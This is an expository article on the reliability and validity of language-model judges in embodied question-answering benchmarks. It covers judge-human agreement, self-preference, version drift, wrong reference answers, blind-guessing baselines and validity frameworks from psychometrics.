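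EmbodiSafety also limits how much a new judge can change the scores, because the judge scores only responses that pass an automatic check on the kind of action. Claude Opus 5.5 passed that check on 72.6% of single images, so it fails the other 27.4% whichever model is the judge.

Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people because the judges can make the same mistakes. A second judge with the same error rates as the one in the example of models A and B would also score A at 55% and B at 51%, so the two judges would agree on the wrong order. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they could plausibly share weaknesses, such as trouble with long answers. Disagreement is more informative because it means at least one of the judges differs from people.

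### Judges that score their own answers

A judge may score related models differently from others. It might favor writing like its own, which would lead it to accept more of both the correct and the wrong answers from similar models. Or it might have learned the same false information as the model it is scoring, which would mainly lead it to accept more wrong answers. Either bias would matter for MFE-ETP, where GPT-3.5 scored both GPT-4V, another OpenAI model, and models from other developers.

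A reference answer doesn't always prevent the second problem. Wang and colleagues describe a question about the first chief minister of West Bengal, where GPT-3.5 accepted the answer Bidhan Chandra Roy even though the reference was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. They suggest that the judge may have relied on its own knowledge and overlooked the reference. A model that had learned the same error would get credit for it.

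The same study shows little sign that GPT-3.5 favoured OpenAI's models overall. GPT-3.5 accepted 13% to 15% of their wrong answers, compared with 8% of DPR + FiD's, but it accepted a far smaller share of their correct ones. It scored ChatGPT-4 almost 13 points lower than people did and ranked its own answers fourth out of five. MFE-ETP can't show whether GPT-3.5 was harsher with other developers' models, because it has human marks only for GPT-4V.

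In CUS-QA, Llama 3.3 was both the judge and one of the five models that answered the text questions. On English questions about Czechia, it accepted about 23% of its own wrong answers, compared with 7% to 16% for the other four models. In Czech, it accepted 5% of its own wrong answers and 3% to 5% of the others'. This could be a bias toward its own answers, but Llama 3.3 was also the best of the five, and a strong model's wrong answers may be closer to the truth and harder to reject.

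A second judge, M-Prometheus, helps to separate these explanations. On the English questions about Czechia, it scored Llama 3.3's answers 19% lower in relative terms than Llama 3.3 did, and the other models' answers 15% to 25% lower. If Llama 3.3 strongly favoured its own answers, we would expect their score to fall more than the others' under M-Prometheus. However, the comparison uses only totals, so it could miss a small preference.

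*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) used a design better suited to the question. GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B each answered 100 questions from three datasets, and each then judged all three models' answers. Three people marked the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The judges' majority vote ranked the models in the same order as the human raters did on every dataset, but some gaps between models differed in size. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Mistral led Llama by 5 points according to the human raters and by 10 according to the judges.

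On that dataset, the judges' majority scored all three models too low, by 2 points for Mistral, 4 for GPT-3.5 and 7 for Llama. Voting can outweigh one judge's preference for its own answers, but not a strictness that most of the judges share. Badshah and Sajjad also report each judge's kappa with human raters. On Llama's TruthfulQA answers, it was 0.74 for Llama itself and 0.78 for Mistral. Kappa doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors, so we can't tell from these figures whether Llama was too generous to itself.

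The judge swap in EmbodiSafety is more recent evidence on whether judges favor related models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash come from three different developers, and a strong preference for related models should have changed some scores by more than 1.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 also led when the judge came from OpenAI or Google, so its lead doesn't depend on a related judge. The swap can't rule out errors that all three judges share. To check for those, people would have to mark a sample of answers from every model being compared, which would give s and f for each model and make it possible to correct the scores.

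## Experiments that change the judge or the scale

When Cui and colleagues rescored EmbodiSafety with other judges, no model's score changed by more than 1.5 points. Other experiments have found much larger effects. In one, switching to a new version of GPT-3.5 as the judge lowered an unchanged video model's score by more than 14 points. The range of the scale can also affect how closely judges agree with people.

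### The same items on three scales

Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items, 25 from each of six text benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions, so the scales allowed equally fine distinctions and differed only in range. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart, to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores.

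The raters scored the similarity of sentence pairs, the toxicity of short texts, decisions in moral dilemmas, the truth of answers to trick questions, news summaries, and a chatbot's open-ended answers. None of the items involves an embodied task. The table gives absolute-agreement ICCs for all 150 items together.

| Scale | Reliability of the 12 people's average | Reliability of the six models' average | ICC between the two averages | Mean difference between the two averages (% of scale) |
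|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5 |

The average human score and the average model score on the 0–5 scale are each so reliable that the ICC between them would be about 0.95 if they differed only through random error. The actual ICC is 0.853, so people and models differ systematically on some items, and adding more raters of either kind wouldn't remove the difference.

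Individual raters were less reliable than these averages. Estimated from the 0–5 figures, the ICC would be about 0.65 between two students, 0.74 between two models, and 0.77 between one student and the average of the other eleven. Li and colleagues also compared each model with the human average, and the ICC was 0.816 for GPT-4o, 0.782 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.744 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.731 for Qwen3 32B, 0.696 for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 0.596 for Mistral 7B. By this measure, GPT-4o agreed with the panel at least as well as another student would have, and Mistral 7B did much worse.

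Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best scale overall, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. With 150 items, the 95% interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.89 for the 0–5 scale and 0.74 to 0.85 for 0–10. These intervals overlap, though the comparison is more precise than they suggest because both scales were used on the same items. The best scale also varied by benchmark, with agreement highest on 0–100 for sentence similarity and on 0–10 for chat answers. Gemini's ICC on the 0–5 scale ranged from 0.782 to 0.820 depending on the temperature, a difference almost as large as the pooled difference between 0–5 and 0–10.

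The lower agreement on 0–10 may also have more to do with the people than with the models. The models agreed with each other slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales. The reliability of the six women's average was about the same on 0–5 and 0–10, but the reliability of the six men's average fell from 0.904 to 0.836. Agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751 for the men and from 0.831 to 0.805 for the women. With so few raters, one or two men who used the 0–10 scale unusually could have caused this. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer OpenEQA's marks from 1 to 5, which are also whole numbers.

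### Why the pooled figure is so high

Agreement differed far more between benchmarks than between scales. These are the results for the 0–5 scale, with the differences in points:

| Benchmark | What raters scored | ICC between people and models | Mean difference (points) | Reliability of people's average | Reliability of models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.51 | 0.978 | 0.969 |
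| MoralChoice | Decisions in moral dilemmas | 0.891 | 0.48 | 0.949 | 0.957 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of short texts | 0.862 | 0.65 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.582 | 0.50 | 0.930 | 0.573 |
| TruthfulQA | Truth of answers | 0.565 | 0.79 | 0.881 | 0.820 |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended chat answers | 0.517 | 0.43 | 0.899 | 0.632 |

The six ICCs average 0.72, but the ICC for all items together is 0.853. MT-Bench has the lowest ICC even though human and model scores differed least on it, by less than half a point on average.

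Both results come from how much the items differ. Some sentence pairs in STS-B mean almost the same thing and others have little in common, so their scores are far apart, while the chat answers in MT-Bench are more alike. If the differences between people and models are roughly normally distributed, the published figures imply that the real differences between items have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on STS-B and only 0.4 on MT-Bench. An error of half a point hardly matters for telling a paraphrase from an unrelated sentence, but it is larger than most of the differences between the chat answers.

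When we pool the two benchmarks, STS-B supplies most of the variance. Under the same estimates, an equal mixture of STS-B and MT-Bench items would have an ICC of about 0.86, even if both had the same average score. If their averages were two points apart, the ICC would rise to about 0.92, because differences between benchmarks also count as real differences between items. Raters would get credit for giving the two benchmarks different typical scores, but this wouldn't help anyone decide which of two chat answers is better. Differences in difficulty between MFE-ETP's eight categories raise its ICC of 0.95 in the same way.

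Pooling also hid how little the models agreed with each other. The average of the six models had a reliability of 0.944 over all the items, which Li and colleagues call a "reliability illusion", but only 0.573 on summaries and 0.632 on chat answers. The two lower figures imply an ICC between two models of about 0.18 on summaries and 0.22 on chat answers, compared with about 0.53 and 0.43 between two students.

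Each benchmark has only 25 items, so the ICCs are imprecise. The 95% interval is roughly 0.17 to 0.75 for MT-Bench and 0.80 to 0.96 for STS-B. The gap between these two is therefore probably real, but the order of the three lowest benchmarks could easily change in another sample.

It is hard to say where EQA would fall in this range. Comparing "microwave" with "Two microwaves" is much like the STS-B task, where raters compare two sentences. Scoring a long explanation, as in CFG-Bench, is closer to scoring a summary or a chat answer. Agreement may therefore be better on short EQA answers than on long ones, but Li and colleagues didn't test either.

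### Separating a judge's strictness from the quality of an answer

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, studied the wording of the prompt. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates the quality of an answer from the behaviour of a judge under a particular prompt. The probability that the judge gives a mark of k or higher is

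P(mark ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))),

where θ is the answer's unobserved quality, βₖ is the quality at which the probability reaches 50%, and α is how sharply the probability rises with quality. Suppose that α is 2 and an answer's quality is 0.5. If the threshold for a 4 is also 0.5, the judge gives at least a 4 half the time. If a new prompt raises the threshold to 1, the probability falls to 27%, although the answer is the same.

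Choi and colleagues made small changes to the prompts of seven judges, adding typing errors or line breaks, or replacing a few words with synonyms. They then measured how much the level of quality that each mark represented changed from one prompt to the next. On their measure, zero means no change and anything up to 0.10 is acceptable. No judge stayed within 0.10 on every criterion. Most results for text were below 0.30, but those for AI-generated images ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. Larger models were often steadier on text. For example, when judging the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o had a result of 0.06 and GPT-4o mini had 0.60.

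The study also reports marginal reliability, the share of the variance in estimated quality that doesn't come from uncertainty in the estimates. It was high for the judges of images, from 0.80 to 0.96. However, their scores had almost no correlation with human scores, according to conference slides by Choi and colleagues, while the correlations for text were between 0.2 and 0.5. A judge can therefore be reliable in this sense and still disagree with people about which images are good. Rescaling can correct a judge that is only too generous, but not one that ranks the images differently.

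Adding points to the scale also raised marginal reliability. On three criteria for scoring dialogue, the average over the seven judges rose from about 0.80 on a three-point scale to 0.93 on a five-point scale, and stayed at 0.93 on a seven-point scale. Some of this increase is expected, since a five-point score carries more information than a three-point one. The increase doesn't show that the judges agreed better with people.

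These results matter less for OpenEQA's text-only judge than for judges that take images as input. Rewording GPT-4's prompt barely changed how OpenEQA's judge ranked the answers. But Du and colleagues give their judge the agent's last camera view, which human checks of text-only judges don't cover. Scoring generated images is also a different task from checking an answer against a photograph, so judges that take images as input need their own human check.

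### One judge's name, three versions of GPT-3.5

Answering questions about videos is closely related to answering them from a recorded tour, as in OpenEQA. *Video-ChatGPT* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scoring method that many later video papers adopted. GPT-3.5 marks each answer right or wrong and gives it a quality score out of 5.

In the one human check Maaz and colleagues describe, people tried to tell human-written question–answer pairs from partly automatic ones. They were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. This is evidence about the quality of the team's training data, but it doesn't test GPT-3.5's scores. The team also rescored longer answers from three models with Vicuna-1.5, an open model. Video-ChatGPT came first or joint first on all five criteria with both judges, but Vicuna's consistency scores were about 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than GPT-3.5's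 on the five-point scale.

The team's published code called OpenAI's "gpt-3.5-turbo", a name that referred to different versions of the model over time. *FreeVA* (Wu, 2024) measured how much the choice of version changed the scores. FreeVA applies an existing image model to video frames without further training. For the larger of two FreeVA models, the table gives the percentage of answers that each version of GPT-3.5 marked as correct on three sets of questions.

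| Version of GPT-3.5 | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 82.4 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| June 2023 | 71.8 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
| January 2024 | 74.4 | 61.1 | 51.6 |

Switching from the March version to the June version lowered FreeVA's scores by 4.6 to 14.4 points. The January version then raised two of the scores and lowered the third, so no single correction converts one version's results into another's. Wu gives no human ratings for these answers, so we can't tell which version was closest to human raters.

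Differences this large can reverse published comparisons. On MSVD-QA, the VaQuitA model scored 74.6% with the March version of the judge, and Video-LLaVA scored 70.7%, probably with the June version. FreeVA lost 10.6 points between those two versions. If VaQuitA lost as much, its score would be 64.0%, well below Video-LLaVA's. Comparisons that use a single version are safer. The larger FreeVA model scored 0.6 to 0.9 points above the smaller one on MSVD-QA with all three versions, although a change of version is more likely to affect two such similar models equally.

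On MSVD-QA, the larger FreeVA model's accuracy was eight points lower with the January version than with the March version, but its average quality score was slightly higher. In a separate test of longer answers, the scores on five criteria changed by at most 0.02 points between versions. This may be because the versions had different thresholds for marking an answer correct, which would affect many borderline short answers without changing the scores for longer ones much.

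Later papers responded by naming the version of the judge they used. *SlowFast-LLaVA* (2024) cites Wu's result and uses the January 2024 version throughout, and *LLaVA-MLB* (2025) uses the same one. Using the same version makes new results comparable, but it doesn't make that version a better substitute for human raters.

### Newer judges change too

Recent models show the same problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese student essays from 0 to 1,000. Strictness changed in all five comparisons between a model and its successor. The largest change was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, where the average score fell by 133 points, or 13% of the scale. Yet the two versions' correlations with human scores were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.53. A team that checked only the correlation would have concluded that the new version was just as good and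 missed the drop in scores.

Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes. The smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

Changing the judge's version can also change how it ranks items or make its scores nearly useless. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each one. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores, and the same version could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones. Its failure therefore depended on the combination of version, prompt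 and task, and testing only one of these could have missed it.

Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judge models on four sets of responses that people had already judged. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 4-billion-parameter one clearly improved agreement with the human verdicts on two of the sets. No upgrade from one MiniMax release to the next made a significant difference.

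### What an agreement study covers

A study of how well a judge agrees with human raters tests one version of the judge with one prompt and one scale. The result may well hold after a small change, as OpenEQA's tests of GPT-4's prompt suggest, but the size of the change is a poor guide to whether it will. Two versions of GPT-3.5 released three months apart differed far more than judges from different companies did in EmbodiSafety.

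Teams often have no choice about changing the judge. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, the last one available for general use, and planned to retire every version of GPT-4 older than GPT-4o by the same date. According to a later OpenAI list, GPT-5, the judge in EmbodiSafety, will shut down on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o, the judge in AbstainEQA, on January 14, 2027. After a shutdown, the standard service no longer accepts requests for the model, so other researchers can't repeat the original scoring or use the same judge to score new models.

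Claude Sonnet 5 is a reasonable substitute for GPT-5 as the judge in EmbodiSafety. Cui and colleagues compared five judges with experts on the same responses, and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the experts slightly less closely than GPT-5 did. For MFE-ETP, Zhang and colleagues compared only GPT-3.5 with people. Anyone who uses that benchmark now needs a different judge, and the 0.95 reported for GPT-3.5 doesn't apply to it.

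## Errors that agreement with human raters cannot reveal

When a judge and a panel of people give every answer in a benchmark the same mark, every agreement statistic, including the intraclass correlation (ICC), is 1. The benchmark's scores can still be wrong. If the reference answer is that a door is closed but the video shows it open, the judge and the people will both mark down a model that answers correctly. If the reference answer is correct and a model guesses it without having seen the door, both will give it full marks. A mistake shared by all the raters counts as agreement in the ICC, so the ICC can't reveal either problem.

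### What the raters had in front of them

Raters can catch a wrong reference answer only if they look at the scene, and in several of the studies described so far they seem to have worked from text. OpenEQA's raters followed a prompt similar to the judge's, which contains the question, the reference answers and the response. Majumdar and colleagues don't mention showing them the video, and Wu and colleagues don't mention showing it to AbstainEQA's raters. In SPATIALAB, the raters read the same text as the judge.

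*Frame of Reference* (2026), a study of situational dialogues, had ten participants each look at four questions and decide whether the model's answer meant the same as the reference. They agreed with the judge on 36 of the 40 answers. The judge sometimes overlooked wrong details, such as a red bottle when the reference was a blue one. The participants could catch this error by comparing the two answers. But if the bottle had really been red and the annotator had written the wrong color in the reference, they couldn't have known.

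Giving people the judge's instructions is a sensible way to check whether the judge follows them, but it tests only how well the judge compares two pieces of text. The same limit applies to the 0.95 in MFE-ETP if its five raters worked from text. If they looked at the images, they may have accepted correct answers that differed from the reference, which could explain part of the 12.5-point gap on spatial questions.

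### Wrong references

Some wrong references are obvious. *Learn 3D VQA Better with Active Selection and Reannotation* (2025) lists examples from ScanQA, a set of questions about 3D scans of real rooms. For "What is the color of the door?", the reference is "door", and a model correctly answered "white". For "How many brown tables is the bench between?", the reference is "coffee table", and a model correctly answered 2. A human rater would notice these errors, but would still have to give the model's answers low marks if instructed only to compare them with the references. If the annotator had written "brown" for the white door, a rater could not detect the error from the text.

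Audits of other benchmarks suggest that such errors are common enough to matter. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 benchmark questions. The share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across benchmarks, and the most common problem was with the reference answer. The report also cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, contain errors. The *Jais 3* audit examined only questions that at least one strong model got wrong, so it would have missed any wrong reference answer that all the models matched.

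OpenEQA's references are probably better than ScanQA's, since two people checked each one against the video. People who watched the tours scored 86.8%. The missing 13.2 points include the viewers' mistakes and correct answers that the references don't cover, as well as any errors in the references.

Even a low error rate can change the order of two good models. Take 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong references:

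| | Correct on the 950 sound questions | Correct on the 50 with wrong references | Repeats the annotator's mistake | True accuracy | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 920 | 50 | 0 | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| Model B | 925 | 30 | 20 | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B scores 2.5 points higher because it makes some of the same mistakes as the annotator. The judge and the human raters agree on every answer.

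A model is most likely to repeat the annotator's mistakes if it was the annotator. *Beyond the Destination* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced EXPRESS-Bench, the benchmark of 2,044 questions on which Du and colleagues later tested their agent. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and reference answers from a picture of what the agent should see at the end of its route, and people then screened them. GPT-4o-mini also answers the questions for the team's agent, Fine-EQA. Using the same model for both tasks doesn't seem to have helped the agent much, because its score fell by less than a point when the team replaced GPT-4o-mini with either of two models from other developers.

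A judge may also depart from a wrong reference that human raters follow. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers in four sets of factual questions and found that judges often ignored the new reference if it conflicted with what they had learned in training. When a reference really is wrong, such a judge might be right, but an agreement study would count its verdict as an error. In EQA, a judge cannot determine the colour of a particular railing, but it has learned that many railings are brown, so it could be lenient towards the typical answers a model would guess.

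### Questions with several right answers

A reference can also be correct but incomplete. *Revisiting 3D LLM Benchmarks* (2025) shows that ScanQA accepts four answers for the location of one couch, including "against wall" and "behind tables". OpenEQA has five references for each question about an object's location. For a standing lamp, they include "next to the bed in the bedroom" and "The room with the bed and the bathroom".

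Five reference answers may still be too few for location questions. People who had watched the tour scored 77.3% on these, their lowest score in any category, compared with 98.7% on questions about an object's state, such as whether it is open or switched on. Some of them may have misremembered where things were, but some probably gave a correct description that didn't match any of the five references. Questions about how to use objects, on which people scored 81.8%, can also have several correct answers, but they have only one reference. For example, opening a window and turning on the fan could both be right answers to a question about how to cool down a room.

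*MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about sound recordings, replaces the single reference answer with a rubric for each question. The rubric describes what would make an answer unfounded, so a model can answer directly, correct a false premise or admit that the evidence is insufficient. The team compared the rubrics with human judgements and revised them. This takes more work than collecting reference answers, but a longer list of locations would never cover corrections or admissions of insufficient evidence.

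### Right answers from models that saw nothing

Guessing is harder to deal with, because the answer and the reference are both correct. Garg and colleagues note that "blindfold" baselines, which receive only the question, exploited regularities in early EQA datasets. On OpenEQA, Majumdar and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 33.5% from the question alone, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4V, which also received video frames.

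GPT-4V's score is 57% of the human score of 86.8%. But if we start from what GPT-4 could guess, GPT-4V covers only 30% of the distance to human performance. The scores by category, from the supplement, show where seeing the scene helped:

| Category | GPT-4, no images (%) | GPT-4V (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 15.4 | 43.4 | 87.9 |
| Locating objects | 20.3 | 42.0 | 77.3 |
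| Attributes, such as colour | 31.5 | 57.2 | 87.9 |
| Spatial understanding | 31.4 | 33.6 | 86.7 |
| Object states, such as open or closed | 51.0 | 63.2 | 98.7 |
| Functional reasoning | 52.2 | 57.4 | 81.8 |
| World knowledge | 34.2 | 50.7 | 87.2 |

GPT-4V scored higher on functional reasoning (57.4%) than on recognising objects (43.4%), but it beat guessing by only 5 points on functional reasoning, compared with 28 on recognising objects. On spatial understanding it beat guessing by about 2 points. GPT-4V answered only 500 questions, or roughly 70 per category, so chance could easily explain gains of 2 or 5 points.

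The gap is smaller when an agent has to explore. GPT-4V scored 41.8% on 184 of those questions, and GPT-4 scored 35.5% without moving or seeing anything. The standard errors are 3.2 and 1.7 points, so this difference could also be due to chance.

More recent models can also answer many questions without the scene. In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?* (2026), three models scored between 74% and 77% with a 3D scene and about 39% with only the text of the question. The same comparison can also show that a model does use the scene. On the harder questions, the best of the three led the next by 5.1 points with the scene but by only 0.4 points without it. Its lead therefore came from how it used the scene, not from better guessing.

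### Guesses made on the agent's behalf

OpenEQA gives no credit for declining to answer. Majumdar and colleagues found that many agents declined anyway, for instance by replying that they didn't have enough information, and that changing the prompt didn't prevent this. They therefore used a language model to detect such replies and replaced each one with a guess from a model given no visual input. All the main results include these guesses.

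This rule matters most for agents that use GPT-4 to read a text description of the scene, because they declined between 36% and 55% of the questions about recorded tours. Similar agents built on LLaMA-2 declined only 3% to 12%, and GPT-4V declined 12%. Majumdar and colleagues report the scores with and without the guesses:

| What the agent reads or sees | Language model | Score with guesses (%) | Score without guesses (%) |
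|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of video frames | GPT-4 | 43.6 | 29.3 |
| Captions of video frames | LLaMA-2 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Object list from ConceptGraphs | GPT-4 | 36.5 | 18.5 |
| Object list from ConceptGraphs | LLaMA-2 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Object list from Sparse Voxel Maps | GPT-4 | 38.9 | 27.3 |
| Object list from Sparse Voxel Maps | LLaMA-2 | 34.3 | 34.6 |
| Video frames | GPT-4V | 49.5 | 46.7 |

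GPT-4 beats LLaMA-2 in all three pairs with the guesses, but the order reverses in all three without them. The same reversal occurs in all three pairs when the agents have to explore. The main paper concludes that agents do better with GPT-4 than with LLaMA-2 and suggests that larger models may be a key to good performance. That conclusion depends on the rule for agents that decline to answer. Half of the 36.5% for GPT-4 with ConceptGraphs came from guesses by a model that hadn't seen the scene.

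The rule has a reasonable purpose, since without it a cautious agent scores worse than one that guesses blindly. Majumdar and colleagues also publish both sets of scores. But a buyer of smart glasses would probably most want to know how often the answers are right when the glasses do answer, and neither set shows this. Comparing the judge with human raters can't reveal it either, because both score the substituted guess.

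### Questions that have no answer

For some questions, declining to answer is the correct response. Before building AbstainEQA, Wu and colleagues asked 50 people to watch videos of indoor scenes and write questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% couldn't be answered from the video. In the paper's opening example, a user asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, and a robot that hasn't been to the bathroom says it is dry. A model forced to guess could easily say the same and would get full marks if the floor happened to be dry.

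When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined fewer than half of the questions it should have. It declined 86.3% of questions that asked for information missing from the video, such as who had put a vase on a table, but only 4.4% of questions with an ambiguous reference, such as "the white cabinet" in a room with more than one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1% overall.

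Simple remedies raised scores without improving judgement. Given detailed instructions about when to decline, one exploring agent declined 99.5% of the unanswerable questions. But it also declined nearly all the answerable ones, so its overall accuracy in deciding whether to answer was 49.7%, about the same as chance.

Training can raise a model's accuracy without teaching it to use the images. Wu and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on answerable and unanswerable questions, and its accuracy in deciding whether to answer rose from 59.6% to 86.5%. It still reached 85.9% when given random images. A version trained on text alone reached 86.5%, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 85.9%. The models had learned that words like "who" often appear in unanswerable questions. In a real house, the same question may be answerable in one room and unanswerable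 in another, so this shortcut would be of little use. Perfect agreement between an automatic judge and human raters would not have revealed the problem, because the measured accuracy would still have been 86.5%.

### Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

EXPRESS-Bench tries to catch guesses by combining the two ratings that Du and colleagues' judge also gave: a mark σ from 1 to 5 for correctness, and a grounding rating δ of 0, 0.5 or 1 for whether the agent's last camera view supports the answer. The score is

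C = (1/N) × Σ (σᵢ × δᵢ)/5 × 100%.

In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the question is whether the artwork on the living-room wall is colourful. The agent says yes, which matches the reference, so OpenEQA's method would give it a 5. But the agent's last view doesn't show the artwork, so δ is 0 and the answer scores 0.

The team also reports C*, which leaves grounding out by setting δ to 1 for every answer:

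| Agent | C*, without grounding (%) | C, with grounding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 62.75 | 36.95 |
| Exploring the edges of the known area | 60.24 | 38.60 |
| Searching relevant rooms | 63.34 | 38.54 |
| Fine-EQA, which combines the last two | 63.95 | 40.55 |

An agent that explores at random scores close to the best agent when only the answer counts, but ranks last when the evidence counts too. Three language models that saw nothing had C* scores between 57% and 59%. These scores look high partly because even a wrong answer gets 20%. Under OpenEQA's formula, the best of the three would score about 49%, Fine-EQA 55% and people 80%. A model can therefore get most of Fine-EQA's score without seeing anything.

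Part of the 23-point drop in Fine-EQA's score comes from the removal of a minimum score, not from lucky guesses. A wrong answer with no visual support earns 20% under C* and nothing under C. To show how many correct answers lacked evidence, the paper would have to report how often σ was high and δ was 0.

The grounding rating also assumes that the evidence is in the last view. This is fair to the agents in the table, which answer from that view, but could penalise an agent that saw the artwork earlier and remembered it. Du and colleagues built an agent with such a memory, but their 78.8% is a C* score.

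Letting the judge see the image can also help when the reference answer is incomplete. The prompt for EXPRESS-Bench includes a question about what to do when it's cold in the living room. The reference answer is a blanket, but the prompt tells the judge to give full marks for turning on the fireplace because the image shows one. Jiang and colleagues don't report comparing either rating with human ones, so EXPRESS-Bench measures something closer to what we want to know, but with less evidence that the judge measures it accurately.

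Jiang and colleagues also call 62.3% of OpenEQA's questions ambiguous, compared with 9.7% of their own. OpenEQA's two checkers removed every question that either found ambiguous, which is hard to reconcile with the 62.3% figure. The checkers watched one tour, though, and a question about "the bedroom" may be clear on the tour but not in the whole house. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they counted ambiguous questions, so the figure is difficult to assess.

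### What validity means

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty in testing intelligence or anxiety, which they can't measure directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such a quality a construct and argued that researchers have to test it through a network of predictions about how it relates to other constructs and to things they can observe. "Understanding a scene" is also a construct. A theory of it would predict, for example, that a model does worse when it can't see the scene, and that its answers change when someone moves the furniture. Agreement between two raters would be one small part of that network.

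Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) brings the different kinds of evidence together under six aspects of validity: the content of the test, the mental processes people use to answer it, the structure of the scoring, how well the results generalise, their relation to other measures, and the consequences of using them. Agreement between raters belongs mainly to generalisation. Blind baselines provide evidence about process, since they show that a model can reach the right answer without seeing the scene. Messick also named two faults that both occur in EQA. A test may leave out part of the construct, as OpenEQA does by never rewarding a model for declining to answer, or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as knowledge of typical houses.

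Messick, and later Michael Kane, held that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected this in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), arguing that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other measures may be useful evidence, but they don't make a test valid.

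Under this narrower view, we can test directly whether what a model sees causes its score. When Wu and colleagues replaced the images with random ones, the trained model's accuracy barely changed, so what it saw wasn't causing its score. Removing the scene from the 3D models' input cut their scores roughly in half, so the scene was causing a good part of those scores. In OpenEQA's blind baselines, GPT-4 scored 33.5% and LLaMA-2 28.3% without seeing anything, so a gap of about 5 points can arise without any difference in perception.

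### One score, step by step

Kane's approach is the most practical way to decide what an ICC can support. In *An Argument-Based Approach to Validity* (1992), he treated the interpretation of a score as a chain of inferences, each needing its own evidence. He later named the main steps scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Majumdar and colleagues conclude from GPT-4V's 49.6% that EQA agents aren't yet ready for real-world use, especially where they need spatial understanding. The table has two rows for the scoring step because the reference and the judge can fail separately.

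| Inference | What has to be true | Evidence for GPT-4V's 49.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: the reference | The references are correct and cover the right answers | Two people checked each question, and location questions have five references |
| Scoring: the judge (the link an ICC supports) | The judge gives the marks that people would give | A Spearman correlation of 0.909 with four raters |
| Generalisation | The questions GPT-4V answered represent others of the same kind | A subset of 500 of the 1,636 questions, with a standard error of 2.0 points if the subset is representative |
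| Extrapolation | The score reflects how well the model understands a scene | GPT-4 scored 33.5% without seeing anything |
| Decision | A model with this score isn't ready for use in homes | Would need trials with users and a view on which mistakes matter |

An ICC between the judge and human raters supports only the claim in the second row, and supports it well if the ICC measures absolute agreement on individual answers. The 0.95 in MFE-ETP supports a weaker version of that claim, that the judge's average for a category is close to the human average.

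Kane advised researchers to concentrate on the most doubtful assumptions. In OpenEQA, the most doubtful is probably the extrapolation from the score to understanding. Raising the correlation with human raters from 0.91 to 0.99 would not support that extrapolation. The decision that GPT-4V isn't good enough is safer, because guessing can only have inflated its score. The same weakness would be more serious if a model scored 85% and its developer claimed that it was ready.

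### Critics of language-model judges, and a reply

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about language-model judges in general. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ones. This is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that two measures of the same thing agree, but it supports the judge only if one of the measures is already known to be valid. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that human ratings of generated text meet this condition, because studies often define their criteria vaguely or not at all, and raters interpret them differently.

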